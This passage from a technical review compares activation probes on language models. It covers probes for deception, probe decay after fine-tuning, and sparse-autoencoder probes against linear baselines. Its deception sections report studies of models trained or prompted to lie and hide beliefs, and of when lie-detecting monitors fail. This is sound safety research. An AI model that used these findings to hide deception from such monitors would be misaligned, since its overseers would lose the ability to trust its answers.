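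| Deception | Scenarios in which only the background makes an answer false | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| Deception | Role-play with an honest and a deceptive answer to each question | 1.000 | 0.706 |
| High stakes | Real conversations, after training on invented single messages | 0.996 | 0.774 |
| Sycophancy | Arithmetic, after training on facts, companies and translations | 0.976 | 0.879 |

Performance dropped least on the new sources that resemble the training data. In the deception training data and the first deception test, the two classes have identical replies and differ only in their system prompts. In the role-play test, they share the system prompt and differ in the reply. A probe that detects only whether the system prompt encourages lying would do well on the first test and score about 0.5 on the role-play test.

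The original Apollo probe scored 0.964 on the same role-play scenarios with a 70-billion-parameter model, so larger models may represent deception in a way that generalizes better. The study suggests that model size mainly explains all its gaps with earlier work, but size seems unlikely to account for the whole gap on high-stakes conversations. The study's attention probe scored 0.755 on real conversations, compared with about 0.96 for the earlier probe. The earlier researchers found an average difference of only 0.03 between an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model. The two projects also used different layers and amounts of training data, and the newer one left chat-template tokens out of the pooling.

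#### When the score runs backwards

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the training data can cause an AUROC below 0.5, so a score that low is not by itself evidence that a model is hiding what it knows. In the paper's game, a system prompt gives the model a secret number, 0 or 1. The model should tell the truth to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for doing this until it lied to every rival in the test.

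A probe for the secret number, trained only on conversations with allies, had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds scored 1.000 on the same hidden states. The true number and the answer the model should give are always the same with allies and always opposites with rivals. A probe trained only on allies could therefore learn either one. If it learns the expected answer, it ranks nearly every pair backwards on rivals, even though the true number is still easy to read from the hidden states.

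The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so some of its advantage may come from the extra data. The system prompt also states the number, and the probe may just be detecting a copy of it. The reversal did not occur in two other models, which learnt to give every rival the same answer regardless of the number. Probes trained on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 on these models.

Jayabahu also found that refitting a probe for each condition can make comparisons between conditions misleading. With 14 different system prompts for one unchanged Llama model, probes refitted for each prompt had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rivals, while a single probe, fitted under another prompt and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. Under one of the prompts, both probes classified held-out ally conversations perfectly, but on rivals the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe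 0.986. Much of the change in the refitted results was therefore in the probes, though anyone who saw only those results might conclude that the prompts had changed how the model represents the truth.

#### Models trained to lie

Cooney, Africa and Irving, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether probes still work when a model has learnt to lie in training rather than being prompted to lie. They first compared detectors on prompted lies by 31 open models with 2 billion to about a trillion parameters. Apollo-style probes had a median balanced accuracy of 0.84 and generally did better on more capable models.

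The researchers then trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide a belief. One, for example, assumed that the user was female and used feminine grammar in French translations, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. To check that the models were lying, the team discarded any response whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. Many earlier models built for such tests may have learnt to output a false sentence without believing it was false, which would make a lie detector's failure on them hard to interpret.

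The team fitted each probe separately for each of these models. The follow-up probe reads the model's answer to the question "did you lie in the last message?" The table shows medians.

| Probe | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up question | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

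The Apollo-style probe had become useless by balanced accuracy, but its AUROC was still 0.75, meaning it ranked a lie above an honest answer 75% of the time. A large part of the drop in balanced accuracy therefore came from a threshold that no longer suited the scores. However, both probes ranked far more pairs of lies and honest answers wrongly than before.

The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. For the gender secret, Cooney and colleagues also tested the original Qwen models, using a system prompt to instruct them to behave in the same way. The Apollo-style probe was near chance even on these models, so this kind of lie was already too different from its training data. The follow-up probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its later decline. Another language model, which read the written reasoning, did better than either probe on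 the trained lies, at 0.82, but the team had selected examples whose reasoning revealed the belief, which gave it an advantage.

### Updating the language model

A company may keep the same probe after quantising or fine-tuning the model. Quantisation stores the model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Fine-tuning trains the model further, often with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. QLoRA applies LoRA to a quantised model.

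*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then used the frozen probes to score the same held-out texts using hidden states from updated versions of the models. It made 2,520 comparisons across four labels, six layers, five seeds and up to twelve updates.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Lost at least 0.05 | Fell below 0.70 |
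|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantisation | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights only, other methods (Qwen) | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and hidden states (Qwen) | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

In both models tested, quantisation was mostly harmless to the probes, but fine-tuning often damaged them. It made no difference whether the correction stayed separate or was merged into the model's weights. The comparisons overlap heavily because they come from only two models and four labels, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other systems.

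The label mattered almost as much as the update:

| Label | Median AUROC before | Median change | Change in recall at 1% false positives | Lost at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −0.067 | 57% |
| Harmful request | 0.946 | −0.024 | −0.100 | 36% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −0.117 | 21% |
| Request the model should refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | −0.033 | 8% |

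These medians include the quantised models, so the typical loss after fine-tuning is larger. In the high-stakes row, AUROC fell by only 0.014, but at a false positive rate of 1% the probe missed about 12 more of every 100 positives. Monitoring AUROC alone can therefore hide a large drop in recall.

The probe for personal information degraded most, perhaps partly because two of the seven fine-tuning updates trained the models to remove such information from text. But retraining a behaviour doesn't always spoil the matching probe. The probe for requests that the model should refuse stayed comparatively stable after safety fine-tuning.

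### Repairing a probe without labels

Fine-tuning seems to have moved the information instead of erasing it. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in the 42 cases tested. Retraining requires labels, but a less demanding repair also worked.

Suppose a clinic's probe has w = (1, −1) and b = 0. An urgent message has the hidden state (3, 1) and scores 2, and a routine one has (1, 3) and scores −2. An update to the language model then swaps the two coordinates. The urgent message now scores −2 and the routine one 2, although the two are as easy to separate as before. The clinic could discover the swap by running the same messages through both models, even without knowing which messages are urgent. It could then swap the coordinates back and keep using the old probe.

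To reuse an old model's probes on a new model, Duan fitted a matrix A so that A·h′ is close to h, where h′ and h are the new and old models' hidden states for the same text at a given layer. The old probe then scores A·h′. The same matrix can be used for every probe at that layer.

In a targeted set of 216 comparisons, 111 probes needed repair, and this method repaired all of them. The standard was lenient, since a probe only had to recover half the lost AUROC or get back above 0.70, but the typical probe recovered much more. Probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Matrices fitted on mismatched pairs of texts made the probes much worse, so the repair depends on real correspondence between the two models.

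The method needs hidden states from both the old and new models on the same texts, so a company needs to save the old model, or its hidden states for a fixed batch of texts, before switching. The company also needs some labelled texts to confirm that the repair worked. Duan trained a second model to predict which probes an update would damage, using only information available beforehand. For types of update that weren't in its training data, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual losses, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average of past results. Such predictions could help a company with many probes decide which to check first.

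### From base models to their successors

Tsatsos found that apparently larger changes to a model did much less damage to probes. The probes for unsafe requests were trained on the hidden states of four base models, which had learnt only to predict text. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its base model. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a reasoning model made by distillation, which here meant training the base model on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model.

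On XSTest, AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.010 for the distilled models and between −0.006 and +0.027 for the chat models. On prompts from OR-Bench, which Tsatsos never used for training, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. The test sets were too small to rule out modest losses, but it is encouraging that AUROC did not drop sharply for any of the eight successors.

Yet the hidden states had moved considerably. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 30° to 35° in the distilled models. If the two classes are round Gaussian clouds whose means are d standard deviations apart along the probe's direction, then

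AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. An AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to d = 1.81. If a 30° turn were the only change, the old probe would keep cos 30°, or 87%, of that separation. This gives d = 1.57 and an AUROC of 0.87. Even a turn that sounds large should therefore cost little.

The real probes did even better, keeping 88% to 98% of the separation that a probe trained on the distilled model itself achieved. Some of the turn was probably at right angles to the probe's weights, so it did not affect the score. Directions for unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt is long, had turned by similar amounts. The angle between old and new directions is therefore a poor substitute for rescoring labelled texts.

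Differences in the tests may explain much of the apparent conflict with Duan's results. The studies broadly agree on XSTest, the only dataset both used. Duan's most stable probe, which detects requests that the model should refuse, came from that dataset and had a median loss of only 0.005. Successful transfer on XSTest is therefore weak evidence about whether a probe for personal information would transfer. The studies also handled layers differently, as Tsatsos chose a suitable layer for each model while Duan averaged over six fixed layers. Tsatsos cites earlier work in which probe directions carried over between models with the same base but not between models with different bases.

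The probes' scores shifted even where their ranking of prompts was preserved. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding OR-Bench prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones.

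## Probes on sparse autoencoder features and the test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) improve probes on 113 classification tasks and found no consistent benefit. A benefit seemed plausible because a linear probe trained on only a few hundred labelled texts can easily learn the wrong direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. An SAE represents each hidden state as a short list of features, many of which people can describe in a few words, such as "mentions of living rooms". If one of these features matches the label, a probe should need few examples to find it.

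### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small neural network that learns from hidden states without any labels. It has two steps, which Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, sets out in much this form:

z = σ(E·h + c)

ĥ = D·z + d

The encoder turns the hidden state h into a much longer list of numbers, z, whose entries are called latents. The function σ sets most of the latents to zero. Each latent has its own fixed vector, stored as a column of D. The decoder then multiplies each vector by its latent's value, sums the results and adds a constant d. This gives ĥ, an approximate copy of h.

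An SAE's width is its number of latents, and its L0 is the average number that are active (nonzero) per token. One SAE for Gemma-2-9B turns 3,584 coordinates into about 131,000 latents, of which about 114 are active per token.

SAE designs differ partly in the sparsifying step. Suppose that five latents have the values (3.1, 0.4, −1.2, 0.2, 1.6) before it.

| Design | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
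| ReLU | set negative values to zero | (3.1, 0.4, 0, 0.2, 1.6) |
| JumpReLU | set values below a learned threshold to zero, here 0.5 | (3.1, 0, 0, 0, 1.6) |
| TopK | keep only the largest few values, here one | (3.1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |

Training looks for an accurate copy that uses few latents. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, give the classic form of this goal, which is to minimise

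½‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first part is the squared error of the copy. The second is an L1 penalty on the latents, weighted by λ. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse copy. Halving every latent and doubling every decoder vector would reduce the penalty without changing the copy, so the classic method also caps the length of each decoder vector at 1. A TopK SAE doesn't need the penalty because it already limits the number of active latents.

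### Building an SAE probe

Kantamneni and colleagues built their SAE probes in four steps:

1. Run the language model on each labelled text and save the last token's hidden state.
2. Pass it through the SAE's encoder to get the latents.
3. Rank the latents by how much their averages differ between the two classes, and keep the top k.
4. Fit logistic regression with an L1 penalty to those k latents.

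The score for ranking latent j is

|(average of zⱼ over positive texts) − (average of zⱼ over negative texts)|

The next table illustrates this for the clinic with five invented latents. To keep the arithmetic simple, each latent has the same value whenever it is active.

| Latent | Value when active | Active on urgent | Active on routine | Mean, urgent | Mean, routine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
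| Chest pain | 8 | 40% | 1% | 3.20 | 0.08 | 3.12 |
| Greetings | 25 | 90% | 96% | 22.50 | 24.00 | 1.50 |
| Describing one's own symptoms | 2 | 80% | 20% | 1.60 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Dates and times | 3 | 40% | 70% | 1.20 | 2.10 | 0.90 |
| French text | 5 | 2% | 2% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

With k = 2, the probe uses the latents for chest pain and greetings. The greetings latent is active on nearly every message in both classes and is selected only because its values are large. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) avoids this by first dividing each latent by its average value when active. In this example, the score then becomes the difference between the two percentages, so symptoms rank first at 0.60 and chest pain second at 0.39, while greetings drop to 0.06. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranks latents by the mutual information between the label and whether the latent is active, which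 also ignores the size of its values. Kantamneni and colleagues used the unscaled difference. A poor ranking matters less when k is larger, and with k = 3 the probe also includes the symptoms latent.

The logistic regression then minimises the usual cross-entropy plus

(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₖ|) / C

An L2 penalty pushes a weight toward zero less strongly as the weight shrinks, so it rarely removes an input altogether. An L1 penalty pushes with the same strength however small the weight gets, so it sets the weights of unhelpful inputs to exactly zero. In the example, an L1 penalty would probably drop the greetings latent.

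### Reasons to expect an advantage, and reasons not to

The main argument for SAE probes is that using a few meaningful inputs limits overfitting. A probe on 16 latents has 17 parameters, compared with 3,585 for a linear probe on Gemma-2-9B's full hidden state.

This comparison flatters the SAE probe somewhat, because choosing the latents also uses the labels. Suppose that the clinic has two urgent and two routine messages, and that 1,000 of the SAE's latents are each active on a random 5% of texts. The expected number that are active on both urgent messages and on neither routine one is

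1,000 × 0.05² × 0.95² ≈ 2.3

About two meaningless latents would therefore separate the training messages perfectly.

There are two reasons to doubt that probes on SAE latents have an advantage over ordinary linear probes. First, the SAE reconstructs the hidden state imperfectly, and keeping only k latents loses more information. Second, the decoder is linear and rebuilds the hidden state by adding up fixed vectors, so any feature it uses should already be present as a direction that an ordinary linear probe could find from labels.

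Barin-Pacela and colleagues object to that last step. If a model stores more features than its hidden state has dimensions, the features' vectors overlap, and a weighted sum that picks out one feature also picks up traces of others. They estimate that recovering a million features, 100 of them active at once, takes about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one. These figures don't show that a linear probe will fail on a particular task, because they leave out constant factors and a probe needs to recover only one label.

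An SAE probe can in principle detect some patterns that a linear probe can't. With a ReLU encoder, it is an MLP probe whose hidden layer is the SAE's encoder, trained on unlabelled text and then frozen, so the labelled examples only determine how to combine the latents. This helps only if the SAE has learned features that suit the label.

### The tasks and the rule for comparing methods

Kantamneni and colleagues deliberately included tasks they expected to be hard. Some involve judging whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether one sentence follows from another, or whether a tweet is happy. Others only involve detecting whether a text contains a phrase such as "blood pressure". Texts ranged from 5 to 1,024 tokens, and the average test set had 1,945 examples.

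Most of the experiments used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where ordinary probes did best on average. The team compared SAE probes with five baselines trained on the raw hidden states:

- logistic regression with an L2 penalty
- logistic regression on principal components
- nearest neighbours, which labels a text according to the most similar training texts
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
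- an MLP with one to three hidden layers

Each baseline got ten settings to choose from. Logistic regression was most often the best of the five.

For the SAE probes, the team first tried the available JumpReLU SAEs for that layer. Probes did better with a higher L0 and a larger k, while the SAE's width hardly mattered. The team then used SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents, with k = 16 and k = 128. It chose these settings using test scores, which gives the SAE probes a slight advantage.

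With so many methods and tasks, some SAE probe will beat the baselines on some task by luck. Suppose two methods are equally good on a task and each test score has an independent error of about 0.02. The higher score will then exceed the true value by 0.011 on average, so a researcher who always reports the higher score will wrongly think that adding the second method improved performance.

The team therefore used a rule it calls the "quiver of arrows". For each task, it picks the baseline with the highest validation AUROC and records that method's test AUROC. It then adds the SAE probes to the candidates, picks again, and records the change in test AUROC. Suppose the best baseline scores 0.91 in validation and 0.90 on the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.89. Someone with access to both methods would pick the SAE probe, and their test AUROC would be 0.01 lower. The rule measures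 how much SAE probes help or hurt someone who has to choose a method before seeing the test results.

### Results in five conditions

With noisy labels or shifted text, validation data doesn't resemble the test data and isn't a reliable basis for choosing a method, so the team compared logistic regression directly with a single SAE probe.

| Condition | What the team varied | Result of using SAE probes |
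|---|---|---|
| Ample data | up to 1,024 training examples | slightly worse on average |
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no meaningful gain at any size |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positives, in both training and test sets | no meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Noisy labels | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped, test labels unchanged | no meaningful gain at any noise level |
| Shifted text | eight tasks with altered test texts | often worse than logistic regression |

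With ample data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on only 14 of the 113 tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected little benefit in this condition, because a large, balanced training set leaves less need for the SAE, but they had hoped for more in the other four.

The team's tie-breaking rule strengthens the evidence from the result for few examples. With a handful of texts, several methods often score perfectly in validation, and the team chose SAE probes when there was a tie. SAE probes were therefore selected often when there were very few texts. If they had been better on average in those cases, the test scores should have gone up.

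The rule can also be unfair to SAE probes, because adding several of them makes it more likely that the selected probe did well in validation by luck. But when the team compared the best SAE probe directly with the baselines, SAE probes still did worse on average in every condition.

One result with noisy labels hinted at the expected benefit. On sentences that were apparently mislabelled in the grammar dataset CoLA, a classifier using a single latent clearly beat logistic regression, perhaps because it has little capacity to learn wrong labels. However, the two were about equally accurate on the full set with corrected labels, so the single-latent classifier must have done worse on the sentences whose original labels were correct.

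The team repeated the tests, except the one on shifted text, on Llama-3.1-8B, using a TopK SAE with about 128,000 latents and an L0 of 55. SAE probes did clearly better on a few tasks with ample data, but again did no better overall. Barin-Pacela and colleagues later reported a similar result on eight text-classification tasks, where TopK SAE probes tied with ordinary probes on one small model and did slightly worse on another.

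### The "living room" latent

Three of the shifted tests translated the text into another language, three altered people's names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two used harder versions of standard language tasks. Each had 300 test examples.

One of the translated tasks is to detect whether a text contains the phrase "living room". A single latent, described as responding to living rooms and parlours, had an AUROC of 0.99 on English texts and 0.64 on French ones. To find out why, the team had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages. The latent was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one. The English test couldn't show that the latent detected English mentions of living rooms rather than living rooms in general.

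The team considered a second explanation, that SAE probes fail on shifted text because some of their latents are spurious features. It chose three tasks on which SAE probes had done badly and, for each task, took the eight latents that differed most between classes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described each latent from examples of text that activates it. OpenAI's o1 then ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task and was told to put likely spurious latents low. The team removed latents from the bottom of the ranking, refitting the probe after each removal.

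| Task | Change in AUROC on shifted text, from eight latents to one |
|---|---|
| "Living room" in French | +0.024 |
| Whether a passage answers a question | +0.052 |
| Whether a person is a politician | −0.077 |

Pruning helped on two tasks, but the gain of 0.024 on the French texts is much smaller than the living-room latent's drop from 0.99 to 0.64, so spurious latents explain little of the failure on those texts. On the politician task, the probe seems to depend on several latents, and removing them hurt performance more than it helped.

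A latent's description also did not always indicate whether the latent would transfer. The table shows four of the eight latents for the living-room task.

| Description of the latent | Rank by relevance | AUROC, English | AUROC, French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living rooms or parlours | 1 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Indoor places and times of day | 2 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Computer systems and engineering | 7 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
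| Laboratory equipment and experiments | 8 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The latent about laboratory equipment ranked last of the eight in relevance but had the highest AUROC on French. Either its description is wrong, or the French test set is unusual in some way. The team didn't investigate further. A clinic that chose latents by their descriptions would face the same problem, so it would still need labelled messages from the new source to check its choice.

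### How stronger baselines changed the result

Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one artificial dataset about biological weapons. Their probes used each latent's maximum over all tokens in the text, and their baseline used the maximum of each hidden-state coordinate. Kantamneni and colleagues argue that this baseline is weak. A latent's maximum often shows whether a meaningful feature appeared anywhere in the text, but a single coordinate usually has no clear meaning, so its maximum is much less informative.

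The team repeated the comparison on a random sample of its tasks. When both kinds of probe read only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of tasks. When SAE probes could use the maximum over all tokens and the baseline still read only the last one, SAE probes won on 19.6%. The team then added attention probes to the baselines so that both kinds of probe could use the whole text, and SAE probes won on 8.7%.

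The paper mentions 60 sampled tasks but lists results for 46, and the three percentages correspond to only 1, 9 and 4 of those 46. These counts match the listed scores if a win requires a lead of more than 0.005 AUROC, which would exclude the many near-ties.

With pooling, SAE probes were never ahead on average across the 46 tasks. The SAE figures are for the SAE with the higher L0.

| Probe | Average AUROC |
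|---|---|
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.934 |
| SAE probe, last token | 0.919 |
| SAE probe, pooled over all tokens | 0.924 |
| Attention probe | 0.940 |

Pooling helps when the evidence may be anywhere in the text. On a hate speech task, last-token logistic regression scored 0.722, the pooled SAE probe 0.788 and the attention probe 0.812. On a task about whether a solution to an everyday physical problem makes sense, the same probes scored 0.885, 0.790 and 0.903. The pooled SAE probe's gain over logistic regression on hate speech can't be credited to the SAE, because the attention probe uses the same tokens without an SAE and scored higher.

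*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by the study's two lead authors, describes this as a recurring pattern. SAE probes also seemed to win on some of the noisiest datasets until the authors stopped using test scores to pick the best method. They had thought only SAE latents could reveal dataset flaws, such as punctuation differences between human and ChatGPT texts, but logistic regression revealed them too. They still found SAEs more convenient for finding such flaws, because public tools provide descriptions of the latents. They also expect their logistic regression check would miss a spurious feature that was only the second or third most important.

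### Eight SAE designs

If SAEs were becoming better at isolating useful features, newer designs should give better probes. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, from the original ReLU version to Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and specific features together. The SAEs came from *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, and all had about 16,000 latents and used activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

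The team averaged each SAE's AUROC over all tasks and kept the best L0 for each design. With k = 16 and ample data, newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. The other conditions also showed at most a slight improvement. Newer designs did reconstruct hidden states more accurately with a given number of latents, so better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a noticeably better probe. *SAEBench* likewise reports that gains on standard measures don't reliably carry over to practical performance.

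The designs may still differ in quality, even without a clear trend. The 113 tasks are now available as a software package, *sae probes*, and Chanin tested how well they measure an SAE's quality. They were the most reliable of the six measures in the audit and distinguished very different SAEs well, but they did poorly at distinguishing variants of the same design. In a related test on artificial data, where the true features are known, probes with k = 16 detected single features with over 99% accuracy for almost every SAE. Yet the average similarity between the SAEs' vectors and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match. When probes already score close to the maximum, a better SAE can raise their scores only slightly.

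### What the study leaves open

Kantamneni and colleagues present their work as one carefully tested data point and don't rule out that SAEs are useful for other purposes. They note that even a perfect set of features might give a probe only a mild advantage, and they accept that further work on SAE probes could change the result. Another team had reported that SAE probes beat ordinary ones on safety-related datasets when they used all the latents, pooled them over tokens, and replaced each value with 1 or 0 depending on whether it passed a threshold. But that team's baselines used only a single token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the threshold on their own pooled probes, the results got worse.

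A reader of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* argued that even an ideal SAE might lose this comparison, for three reasons:

- The study used one layer for every task. A label might match a few clear features at some other layer, and an ordinary probe can make up for a poor layer by combining many weak clues.
- Some labels, such as whether one sentence follows from another, may not match a clear feature at any layer.
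- Other labels may combine so many features that a limit of k latents leaves some of them out.

Someone replying in the discussion accepted that using one layer somewhat favours ordinary probes, but expected other layers to make little difference. Including several layers in the choice of methods would settle this. The other two objections support using SAEs to find out what a model represents, which the study didn't test. They don't help someone who needs a classifier, because their labels may well be of these kinds.

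## Other evidence for and against sparse-feature probes

Only eight of the 113 tasks tested SAE probes on text that differed from the training data, where a probe with a few meaningful inputs should have the best chance of outperforming an ordinary linear probe. A team at Google DeepMind ran a larger experiment on such text, and ordinary linear probes also did better there. Several other teams have reported better results with SAE probes, but mostly against baselines that used less of the text.

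### Harmful requests from new sources

Smith and colleagues had put a lot of work into SAEs and wanted to know whether SAEs help with a task that people care about for other reasons. They chose to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. A prompt counted as harmful even if it contained a jailbreak that got the model to comply. They used 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 held-out prompts from the same sources and 3,850 from new sources.

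| | Training sources | New sources |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | HarmBench, Alpaca | AdvBench, OR-Bench, an internal set of chats |
| Jailbreaks | AIM, two role-play prompts, a computer-generated suffix | Evil Confidant, Pliny |
| Harmless requests about harmful text | count its words, ignore it | repeat it in capitals, list synonyms |

A probe that reacts only to dangerous words misclassifies the prompts in the last row, because they contain harmful text but no request for the model to act on it.

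The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and held-out prompts and 0.999 on the new sources. A probe on the single best latent couldn't fit the training prompts well. With about 20 latents, SAE probes fitted the training prompts and did almost perfectly on the held-out ones, but they were clearly worse on the new sources, the opposite of what the team had expected. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

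In a second experiment, the team removed the limit on the number of latents by training a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction of each hidden state. On same-source prompts, this probe scored only 0.002 lower than one trained on the original hidden states. On new sources it scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower with the fine-tuned SAE. The SAE therefore seems to discard information that hardly matters for prompts from familiar sources but does matter for prompts from new ones, and a same-source test would not reveal this.

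The experiment had little room to show an advantage for SAEs, because an SAE probe can't visibly improve on a linear probe that scores 0.999. The linear probe also benefited from an SAE, because the team had first used SAE latents to find and remove differences between the datasets, such as the question marks. Without that cleaning, the linear probe might have learnt those differences and done worse on new sources.

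Probes on SAE features also did worse than ordinary probes in two other studies of unfamiliar text. In Fomin's test on unseen datasets of malicious prompts, the SAE probe had an AUROC of 0.838, compared with 0.912 for the ordinary probe. Smith and colleagues cite work at Apollo Research in which linear probes were better than SAE probes at detecting deception.

### Favourable results and their baselines

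Much of the interest in SAE probes goes back to Anthropic's *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), the study of biological weapons that found a slight advantage for them. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) note that Anthropic trained the SAE partly on data related to the task. A downloaded general-purpose SAE lacks that benefit. Tillman and Mossing report that Anthropic's SAE probes still generalized poorly to unfamiliar text.

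*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer lead for SAE probes over a hidden-state baseline. The SAE probes read all the latents as ones and zeros, while the baseline read only the last token. On tasks such as recognising jailbreaks and toxic messages, the SAE probes also beat a classifier based on word counts.

The same mismatch accounted for more than half of the SAE probes' wins in Kantamneni's pooled comparison, so it may explain much of this lead. The probe may also be partly measuring text length, because the method adds up each latent's values over all tokens before applying the threshold. Longer texts produce larger totals and so switch on more latents.

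Gallifant and colleagues also tested toxicity detection in five languages. The full set of latents reached an F1 of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for hidden states. Probes trained on English scored 15% to 20% lower when tested on other languages. In these tests, the full set of latents produced the best individual scores, but small sets of 10 to 50 latents had a higher average and varied less. The average and the variation matter more to someone who needs a probe to work in an unfamiliar language, because they can't count on getting the best score.

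In another test, the team predicted whether the chat version of Gemma 2 9B would answer a question correctly. Latents from the 2-billion-parameter model worked nearly as well as those from the 9B model, and sometimes better. The probes may therefore have detected the question's difficulty, which any model can represent, more than the larger model's knowledge.

### Personal data at Rakuten

The strongest favourable result comes from Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in it. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a filter Goodfire built for Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to Rakuten's AI agent. The filter used a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states to classify each token separately. To protect Rakuten's users, the team trained it only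 on messages written by language models, then tested it on real messages.

On real messages, the SAE probe had higher recall than probes on raw hidden states, and it beat two attention probes, one on hidden states and one on latents. It also lost much less accuracy than the raw probes when moved from synthetic to real text. Rakuten put the SAE probe into use. But a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, matched the SAE probe when predictions had to mark exactly the right tokens, and beat it when they only had to cover half of them.

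Goodfire suggests several reasons for the difference from earlier studies. The gap between training and real text may have been larger. The SAE had 8 latents for each coordinate of the hidden state, while earlier ones mostly had 32. The task was to label tokens instead of whole texts. Many messages were also in Japanese, which Llama-3.1-8B handles less well than English. This last explanation fits the results on synthetic text, where SAE probes won in Japanese and on the mixture of languages, but not on English alone. However, that comparison used different SAEs, and for Japanese a different version of Llama, so it can't isolate the effect of language.

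The type of classifier is another possible cause. The SAE probe was a random forest and the main raw probe used XGBoost. Both combine decision trees, which split the data on one variable at a time. This suits latents better than raw coordinates. Goodfire also tried logistic regression and chose the best classifier for each kind of input. But if it made that choice on synthetic text, a plain linear probe might have generalized better to real messages. Testing a linear probe on Rakuten's messages would settle this.

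### Asking the model before probing

Tillman and Mossing, at OpenAI, compared SAE probes with prompted probing, which needs no SAE. The builder adds a question after the text and probes the last token of the combined prompt. The clinic could add "Does this message describe an emergency? Answer Yes or No." The probe reads the hidden state from which the answer would come, so the model doesn't have to write one.

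The test used a version of GPT-4o and four labels: harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and positive film reviews. The SAE had 512,000 latents, and its probe used the maximum activation of each of the 1,000 latents that differed most between the classes. The other methods were a last-token probe without a question and the model's preference for "Yes" over "No".

Prompted probing generally needed the fewest labelled examples. With plenty of examples, it and the SAE probe were about equally good, and both usually beat the plain last-token probe. With enough training data, all three could beat the model's own answer, by the widest margin on wrong factual answers. Film reviews were an exception for the SAE probe, which did worse than the last-token probes when data was scarce. Reading the latents at only the last token worked better for these reviews, probably because the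 model had already summarised the sentiment by then.

The team also trained probes on English and tested them on other languages, and trained them on one kind of conversation and tested them on another. Prompted probing matched or beat the plain probe in all four comparisons, with equal performance on test data from the same source as the training data. The SAE probe did worse than the plain probe in two of the four.

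These comparisons leave out attention probes. The team tried max and mean pooling of raw hidden states, but both did worse than the last token, so pooling alone doesn't explain the SAE probe's gain, though learned token weights might. The harassment test also had only 149 positives. At an AUROC of 0.9, that gives a standard error of about 0.02, which is too large to separate methods that nearly tie.

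Combining a question with an SAE probe added little. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the two do similar jobs, since the question leads the model to gather relevant information at the last token, while taking each latent's maximum across tokens gathers it outside the model.

The extra cost depends on where the question goes. Suppose the clinic checks a conversation of 1,000 tokens for ten labels, each with a question of 30 tokens. If the question comes first, the model has to process the conversation again for every label:

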